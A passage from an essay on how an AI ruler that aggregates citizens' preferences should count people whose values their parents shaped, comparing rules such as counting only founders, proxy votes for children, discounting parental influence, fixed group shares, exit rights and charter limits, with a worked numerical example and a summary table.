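Millum accepts limits on what parents may do. Brainwashing that leaves a child unable to think for herself damages her capacity for autonomous action, and Millum finds it plausible that parents who refuse to tolerate any alternative to their views act wrongly. A ruler that wanted to judge what Ruth heard every evening would need a standard of this kind, such as Hohl's requirement that children have significant influences their parents don't control.

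Feinberg recognised that heredity and early surroundings have already given a child some direction before anyone starts to think about education, and he thought parents should respect that "initial bias". Millum replies that a shy child still benefits from practising her social skills and a lazy one from exercise. Respecting a child's first inclinations also influences the adult she becomes.

Even if people dispute the standard, judging upbringings has practical advantages over judging preferences. A ruler can publish rules for schools in advance, apply them to both groups and let parents challenge the evidence. If it makes a mistake, a school has to change its timetable, but no citizen loses influence. But such rules come too late for Ruth, and for Claire, who has to live under a law that Ruth's parents helped to set by the way they raised their daughter.

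### Why a discount suits welfare better than a say

Christman distinguishes two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know their own minds best, and the other is that speaking for themselves is their role, whether or not they know their own minds. The first reason is weak for almost everybody. Christman reviews psychological research showing that people misjudge their motives in regular ways, such as by crediting successes to themselves and blaming failures on circumstances. Claire's account of why she likes open shops may be no more accurate than Ruth's account of why she likes closed ones.

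When the ruler is deciding where to build a clinic, it matters how accurately people's stated preferences reflect their needs. Ruth says she can manage with a clinic two hours away, while Claire complains bitterly that an ambulance takes 20 minutes. A ruler that took both women at their word would spend the money on Claire. But Ruth's contentment may be an adaptive preference, so the ruler has good reason to look at other evidence, such as how many women in her community die in childbirth. Discounting what Ruth says would give her a closer clinic than she asked for, which she would be free not to use.

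Discounting Ruth's preference about the dial would give her less than she asks for, and she couldn't opt out of the result. A mistake would also be harder to correct than one about the clinic. If Ruth doesn't want the clinic after all, the ruler has wasted some money and can see that the waiting room is empty. If it has wrongly reduced her say, she has less influence over every later decision, including decisions about whose preferences to discount. Claire gains from doubt about whether Ruth's view of the law should count, but not from doubt about whether Ruth needs a doctor.

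This argument depends on why the ruler counts preferences at all. Christman contrasts two liberal traditions. In one, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, the state exists to coordinate people's separate interests, so a citizen who is wrong about her interests spoils the result. In the other, which includes Immanuel Kant, political principles are valid only for people who can embrace them from their own point of view. Christman favours the second and sums up its attitude by imagining citizens who tell each other that they may often be mistaken about their interests, "but nevertheless you always get to speak for yourself on such matters".

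A machine like Russell's looks closer to the first tradition, because it treats what people do and say as evidence of what would satisfy them. A distorted preference is then poor evidence, whether the decision concerns clinics or the law. Someone who accepts this view of government can consistently want to discount Ruth's preferences on both. But a ruler that follows only the preferences its programmers consider well formed loses much of what made following everyone's preferences seem fair.

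In the second tradition, having a say also requires being able to speak. Christman thinks people partly make a position theirs by stating it to others, giving reasons and taking responsibility for it. If the ruler inferred Ruth's view of the dial from her shopping habits or a brain scan, the inference could be perfectly accurate, but Ruth would not have done any of these things.

Christman does require that a citizen be able to reflect on her values and not hold glaring contradictions that she refuses to admit. This minimum works like a voting age, with everyone above it counting equally, and Christman insists that people who fall short of demanding ideals of self-knowledge should still represent their own values. Ruth runs a household, follows an argument and changes her mind when a neighbour proves her wrong. These abilities count against the objection that schooling like hers leaves people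 below the minimum, and her wish for a day of rest is no evidence that she can't think.

Control over what a woman reports is a separate problem from control over how her preferences formed. If her husband sits beside her while she answers, or tells her AI agent what to report, the ruler is recording his preference under her name. The ruler can address this by asking her in private, without giving anyone's preferences less weight.

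The ruler could handle doubts about Ruth's past in a similar way. It could tell her about the burned letters and pay for her to spend a month with her aunt. To avoid steering her by its choice of information, it could let people who left the community and people who stayed each decide what she should hear. Then it would ask her again. The kidnapped revolutionary similarly needs the truth about her captivity and time to decide what to make of it. This approach keeps the useful part of Christman's test but lets Ruth, not the ruler, decide what her history means. She might refuse the visit, or come back wanting the dial at 60. If she still wanted 100, the ruler would count 100, even if her father had intended that when he took her out of school.

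## Counting rules that would reduce the gain from shaping children

If the ruler counts Ruth's preference in full, her father keeps the influence he gained by raising her to hold it. Designers could reduce that gain by changing whom the ruler counts, how much weight each person has, or what the ruler may decide. The generation in which group A grew from 40% to 52% of adults is a convenient test of each change.

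In a society of 100 adults with one child each, 40 children grew up in A's homes. Their parents' transmission rate was 0.5, so 20 of them took A's values from their parents. The other 20 each copied a random adult, so 8 joined A and 12 joined B. The 60 children in B's homes, whose parents made no effort to pass on their values, also copied random adults, and 24 of them joined A. Once these children have replaced their parents, a ruler that weights every adult equally counts 52 people in A. It sets the dial at 52 if it averages and at 100 if it follows the majority.

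### Counting only the founding generation

The bluntest rule gives a say only to people who were alive when the ruler took power. The AI safety researcher who argued in 2025 that AI could seal off closed communities thought it plausible that societies would limit the vote this way. Under this rule, A keeps its 40%, so the dial stays at 40 under averaging and at 0 under majority rule, and raising children can't move it. Neighbours therefore have no political reason to object to what A's parents teach.

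The rule keeps that peace by denying a say to everyone born later. If medicine kept all the founders alive and each person had one child, half of all adults would have no say after one generation, and two thirds after two. The "all subjected principle" in political philosophy holds that people should have a part in decisions they must obey, and Baum notes that women's suffrage follows it. The rule withholds a person's say for life, rather than for 18 years as a voting age does. The ruler could still look after the welfare of people without a say, but those people would depend on the founders' goodwill.

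Even with a fixed electorate, the result can change as founders die. If half of A's founders and two thirds of B's had died, each group would have 20 left, and A's share would be 50%. The ruler could prevent this by counting the recorded wishes of the dead, but then the dial might stay at 40 long after everyone who wanted it there had died. Founders can also change their minds, so people who would have competed to influence children would compete to persuade founders instead, and each founder's support would matter more as their number fell. If designers announced the rule ten years in advance, any group could add permanent voters by having children before the deadline.

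The founders could decide to admit others. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let the majority of their extrapolated wishes settle whether to extend citizenship, for instance to chimpanzees. In the day-of-rest society, B's founders have 60% of the say, and they would have to admit a generation in which A has a majority. They might do so, as men did when they voted to give women the vote. But if the ruler published forecasts, B's founders would know how much influence they would lose by admitting the new generation.

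### Votes cast for children, and votes cast by copies

The opposite approach would count children from birth and let their parents vote for them. This is called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who proposed it in 1986. It is appealing because governments now have little electoral reason to consider people under 15, who make up a quarter of humanity.

If every adult has one child, each casts two votes under Demeny voting, and A stays at 40% until the children grow up. But a group with larger families gains votes relative to the rest, like the earlier group with 10% of adults and three times as many children per adult as everybody else. If its 10 adults have 30 children and the other 90 adults have 90, its parents cast 40 of the 220 votes, or 18%. The group gets this share at once, whatever the children go on to believe. Without Demeny voting, it would have to wait a generation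 for any gain, and the gain would depend on its transmission rate.

Letting parents vote on behalf of their children until age 18 increases the reward for having children and removes the need to persuade those children until they are adults. It disadvantages adults without children and any child who disagrees with the parent voting for them. A ruler that could read a twelve-year-old's mind might correct some of those votes, but it could do little for a six-year-old, whose opinions on matters such as shop hours mostly come from the parents.

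Digital minds would make the same problem much worse. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who have written about how humans might share a society with such minds, point out that equal voting is hard to reconcile with voters whom anyone can copy cheaply. In the day-of-rest society, A would need only 21 copies of a sympathetic program to outvote B by 61 to 60. Copying has the same effect as raising children with a transmission rate of 1, but without the wait for them to grow up. Baum adds that if a manufacturer has produced a great many minds of one type, a single successful cyberattack could change what all of them want, a danger that human families don't pose. Baum suggests that minds this vulnerable perhaps shouldn't have standing at all.

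Counting only the founders would deal with copies made later, as would making all the copies of a program share one vote. Sharing a vote seems reasonable for software, but some of its difficulties appear only when designers try something similar with families.

### Discounting what parents taught

Designers could instead count the new generation but give less weight to values that came directly from parents. At half weight, the 20 children who took A's values from their parents count as 10, so A has 42 of a total weight of 90, or 46.7%. At zero weight, A has 32 of 80, or 40%.

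Without the 20, everyone left copied a random adult of the previous generation. 40% of those adults were in A, so 40% of the copiers are too, which is why the result matches the old figure. It would be the same however hard either side's parents tried to shape their children and however many children they had, as long as someone was left to count.

This rule takes away the say of 20 people, a fifth of the generation. All of them grew up in A's homes and want the dial at 100. Of A's 32 remaining supporters, 24 come from B's homes, so people who keep the day would be represented mostly by those whose parents never did. A closed community that passed on its values at a rate of 0.85 would lose the say of 85% of its children, compared with 20% for ordinary families with a rate of 0.2.

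The rule can take away people's say without changing either group's share. If B's parents had also transmitted at 0.5, the two sides' efforts would have cancelled out and A would have stayed at 40% without any discount. Zero weight would still remove 50 of the 100 new adults from the count, 20 from A and 30 from B, and leave A at 40%.

The ruler would also have to identify the 20. Of the 40 children from A's homes, 28 joined A, and 8 of those would have joined even if their parents had never mentioned the day. All 28 may give the same reasons for what they want, and probably none of them knows which group they belong to. The ruler would need to judge whose values are their own, which philosophers have not settled even for invented cases. It could avoid judging individuals by giving each of the 28 a weight of 8/28, or about 0.29, which also leaves A with 40%. But then a child from A's homes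 could get a full vote only by disagreeing with her parents.

A's families could avoid the discount by sharing out the teaching. If a neighbour teaches the children on Mondays and a church school gives the rest of the lessons, the ruler may class the lessons as the influence of society at large. If half of the 20 learn A's values this way, that half counts in full and A returns to 46.7%. The discount would therefore favour the organised communities that already have the most to gain.

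Discounting only parents' influence would also increase the gain for whoever runs the schools. In the earlier example, a curriculum that favoured A raised A's share from 40% to 44.8%. If the ruler ignored what parents had taught, A's share would reach 46%, because the ruler would no longer count the effect of B's parents shielding some children from the textbooks' influence. To discount the state's influence as well, the ruler would have to measure the influence of every teacher.

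### Fixing each group's share

A ruler could assign weight to groups instead of individuals, permanently giving A 40% of the total and B 60%, and divide each share equally among the group's members. After A has grown to 52 people, each of them has a weight of 0.77, while each of B's 48 members has 1.25. A group no longer gains influence by growing, because each new member reduces the weight of the others. Under averaging, the dial stays at 40, and under majority rule B keeps winning even though most people now want the shops to close.

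How well this rule works depends on what makes someone a member of A. If wanting the dial at 100 is enough, the ruler stops responding to changes in what people want. If all but one member of A came to agree with B, the remaining member would hold 40% of the say alone.

Suppose people choose a register instead. A could then have 12 of its 52 members register with B. The 40 who stay would still control all 40 of A's points, and the 12 who move would make up a fifth of B's enlarged register, which would give them 12 of B's 60 points. The dial would go to 52. If 32 members moved, it would go to 64, well above A's share of the population. B's members could do the same in reverse, and both groups would soon be arguing over who was a genuine member.

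Group membership is harder to fake when it is assigned by birth, but this doesn't stop persuasion. Of the 40 children from A's homes, 28 want the dial at 100, which adds 28 of A's 40 points. Of the 60 from B's homes, 24 want the same, which adds 24 of B's 60 points. The total is 52, the same as if the ruler had done nothing.

Birth registers do stop a group from gaining influence through larger families. The 10% group with three times as many children would keep 10% of the say, rather than rising to 25%, even if every child stayed in the group. Each of its children would have a third of the say of a child from an ordinary family, much as copies of a program might share one vote. This seems fair for software because the owner chose to make the copies, but children don't choose how many siblings they have, and those from large families must obey the same laws as an only child.

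Fixed shares also preserve the divisions that existed when the shares were set. A young couple who want the dial at 50 belong to neither side, and their children might care more about rents than about the day of rest. Lebanon allotted its parliamentary seats to Christians and Muslims at a ratio of six to five, based on a 1932 census. The ratio lasted until the agreement that ended the civil war made the shares equal, and the country has never held another official census. Some groups would rather not have one, because it would show how far the shares differ from the population.

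### Teaching children about other lives and letting them leave

Counting everyone equally is easier to accept if the people counted had some chance to turn out differently. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a classic defence of a state that does little beyond protecting people and their property, ends by describing a world of many separate communities. Each follows its own idea of a good life, and people are free to join or leave. A central authority keeps communities from attacking one another and enforces the right to leave.

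Scott Alexander sketched a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). As *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* summarises it, small nations can live as they please, and a global body called UniGov may interfere only to make sure that people can leave.

Under this plan, an AI ruler could set policy separately for each community. Shops would close on the day of rest in A's towns but not in B's, even if A won over another 12 people. This would remove much of the political reason for shaping children, but that reason would return if A needed more land for its growing population or if the two groups shared a railway. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, applies Nozick's idea to a world with advanced AI and points out that existing states own nearly all the land, so people who want to start a new kind of society have nowhere to go.

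Nozick admits that children are the difficult case. He thinks somebody must make sure they know what other ways of life exist, but a strict community may consider it important that its young people never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He doesn't resolve this conflict. He also doesn't settle what people owe a community when they leave it, for instance if it paid for their education on the understanding that it would benefit from their skills.

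A blog post, *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, compares two ways of filling the gap. The state could require every community to teach literacy, mathematics and something about other lives, or it could let grown children sue their parents or the community's leaders for a hopelessly inadequate education. The post argues for lawsuits, because officials could use a general standard to prescribe the correct view on contested questions. It also predicts that trade with outsiders would bring in skills and news. But lawsuits are a weak check on control over what people want, because the more completely an upbringing has shaped a child's wants, the less likely the child is to sue. Ruth, for example, is content with her schooling and would never sue.

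The same weakness affects exit rights generally. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that Nozick first tests his idea on imaginary worlds. Anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, and the inhabitants can leave by imagining a better world. If everyone chooses to stay, the world is a utopia for them. Nozick has to forbid creators to decide what the inhabitants will want, because otherwise a creator could fill even a grim world with people who think it the best one possible, and their staying would be no evidence that it was good. No such rule applies to parents. They can't determine what a child will want, but a community with a rate of 0.85 comes fairly close to doing so.

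Bader adds that in practice people may stay in a place they don't like because moving costs too much. Some Amish adults may be in that position, although the law lets them leave. A real exit right is therefore a protected and *usable* ability to leave the community where one was raised. For Ruth at 18, that might have meant an income, a place to live, and an aunt whose letters reached her.

If measures like these cut A's transmission rate from 0.5 to 0.3, A would grow from 40% to 47.2% instead of 52%. The gain would fall from 12 points to about seven, and every adult would still count in full. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large. The measures could even raise the rate, because families may see official visitors who tell children about other lives as similar to the people who banned German from American schools.

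The rule burdens closed communities most. Some of them keep children ignorant of the alternatives as part of their way of life, and they would lose members whom they now keep. They could meet the requirement in form only, by having an elder teach the required lesson about outsiders with open contempt. Rival groups could also abuse the rule. If B's supporters ran the office that helps young people leave, they could easily turn it into a recruiting service.

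Ramsahoye wants to protect entry as well as exit, and describes how AI could defeat both. A community could have AI screen every message that crosses its border. In the extreme case, it could design members whose values suit it, so it would never need to stop them from leaving. A passage by Aaron Aggarwal in the same essay describes a trade-off that no law protecting exit removes. Anything that lets members out of a small culture also lets a larger one in, so the filters that keep the small culture from dissolving also trap its members. Aggarwal considers it an open question whether a filter could prevent the culture from dissolving without trapping its members.

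### Rights that the ruler cannot change

Designers could also bar the ruler from deciding some questions, without changing anyone's weight. A founding charter might forbid any majority to impose a single view on all schools. In the example where a 52% majority chose the curriculum, A's share would stay at 52% instead of climbing to 94%. But the charter would not prevent the rise from 40% to 52%, which happened in people's homes.

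A charter can still make that rise matter less by limiting what the winners get. Suppose it keeps the dial between 20 and 50, so that everyone has a few quiet hours and shops can always open for at least half the day. Under majority rule, A's growth to 52% then moves the dial by 30 points, from 20 to 50, instead of by 100. Under averaging, the dial moves from 40 to 50 instead of to 52, so the limits make little difference. Such limits reduce the gain from shaping children most where one side would otherwise have taken everything. They would also assure B's members, as no counting rule can, that A's children will never be able to close their shops altogether, which might make B's members more willing to leave A's schools alone.

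Someone has to set the limits, and a majority that wants the dial at 0 will ask who decided on 20. Yudkowsky objected to writing rights into an AI at the start because programmers would impose their own convictions and get some of them wrong. He also thought that such rules tend to be harder to remove than to add once they are part of the structure. A charter that protected parents' control over schooling could do lasting harm if people later came to see that control as a mistake.

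Yudkowsky did guess, however, that whatever replaced his starting procedure would contain a bill of rights, possibly one that bound every later system even if people changed their minds. His objection concerns who writes the rights, so citizens could still write them. Timing matters a great deal because while A has 40% and could plausibly reach 52%, neither group can be sure of winning, and both have reason to want protection for the losing side. After three generations of one-sided schooling, 94% of citizens would have no such reason. If citizens wait for the ruler to discover which rights people want, schooling may already have determined the answer.

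Someone would still have to run the schools. Parents, local boards or an independent agency could take over, and each would shape children in its own way. People seeking influence would also turn their efforts to whoever interprets the charter. Human judges can stretch a rule, as the majority did in the Maryland storybook case when it applied a ruling about Amish teenagers to a picture book, but they eventually retire. An AI ruler that interpreted the limits on its own power would be harder to trust than a court, even if it could quote those limits accurately.

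Baum describes a hybrid that needs no list of rights, in which an AI aims mainly at people's experienced welfare and follows their combined values wherever this wouldn't reduce welfare by much. Such a ruler would build the clinic near Ruth's village whether or not she asked for it, and a group that raised contented daughters could not use numbers alone to win a policy that made people miserable. Preferences would still decide the day of rest, where either answer might suit people about equally well, so A's growth would still affect the outcome. Baum warns that people could manipulate a welfare standard too, for instance by changing how much a being can feel.

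### A standard from outside the count

Each group could make an equally respectable case for the rule it prefers. B's leaders, looking at a forecast of 52%, could argue for counting only the founders, and A's leaders could argue for counting every adult. Baum gives a general warning that designers can choose an ethically defensible rule for an indefensible reason, because several defensible rules are always available and it is easy to see which gives the result one wants. Designers would be more believable if they settled on a rule before anyone had calculated who would gain.

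These rules would still need a standard for which influences on children are acceptable. Baum offers three possible tests for telling good manipulation from bad. An influence may be good if the existing process for combining people's values supports it, if it improves the choice of who is counted and how, or if it is good under an ethical theory that doesn't rely on combined values.

The school that turned 52% into 94% shows why we have to rely mostly on the last of these. Citizens chose the curriculum by majority and went on choosing it, so it passes the first test. By the second, it does no harm, since the ruler counts every adult and records correctly what each one wants. Baum makes the same point with a more brutal example. If standing belongs to all living adults, killing some of them doesn't make the count any less accurate. If the country's laws allow the killing, only an ethical view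 that doesn't depend on the count can explain why it is wrong.

This is why Baum looks for the standard outside society's combined values. For children, possible standards include Hohl's requirement of influences that parents don't control, the child's right to an open future, which Feinberg defends, and a religious community's right to raise its own children. Citizens disagree about all of them, and a vote to choose one would count people whose upbringing had already inclined them toward a particular answer.

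This difficulty is serious, but it affects some rules more than others. Applying a discount requires judging every citizen's mind, while an exit right requires agreement only on what a young person must be able to learn and do. People who disagree about religion might still agree on that. If the standard turns out to be wrong, the people it affected can still vote to change it.

The table sets out what each rule does to the generation in which A would otherwise have grown from 40% to 52%.

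| Rule | A's share of the say | Who bears the cost | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every adult equally | 52% | Those who must live with the results of other people's child-rearing | Larger families, organised upbringing |
| Count only the founders | 40% | Everyone born later | Births before the deadline, pressure on the surviving founders |
| Let parents vote for children | 40% at first, 52% once the children are adults | Adults without children, children who disagree with their parents | Larger families |
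| Half weight for values taught by parents | 46.7% | A fifth of the generation, who have half a say | Teaching through neighbours and churches |
| Zero weight for values taught by parents | 40% | The same fifth, who have no say | The same, with more to gain |
| Fixed share for each side of the dispute | 40% | Members of growing groups, people who fit neither side | Signing up with the other side |
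| Fixed share for each group by birth | 52% | Children from large families | Persuading other people's children |
| Knowledge of alternatives and a usable right to leave | 47.2% if A's rate falls to 0.3 | Closed communities | Hostile lessons about outsiders, recruiting by those who help people leave |
| Fixed rights over schools and the dial | 52%, but the dial can't pass 50 | Whoever the rights wrongly bind | Influence over those who write and interpret the rights |
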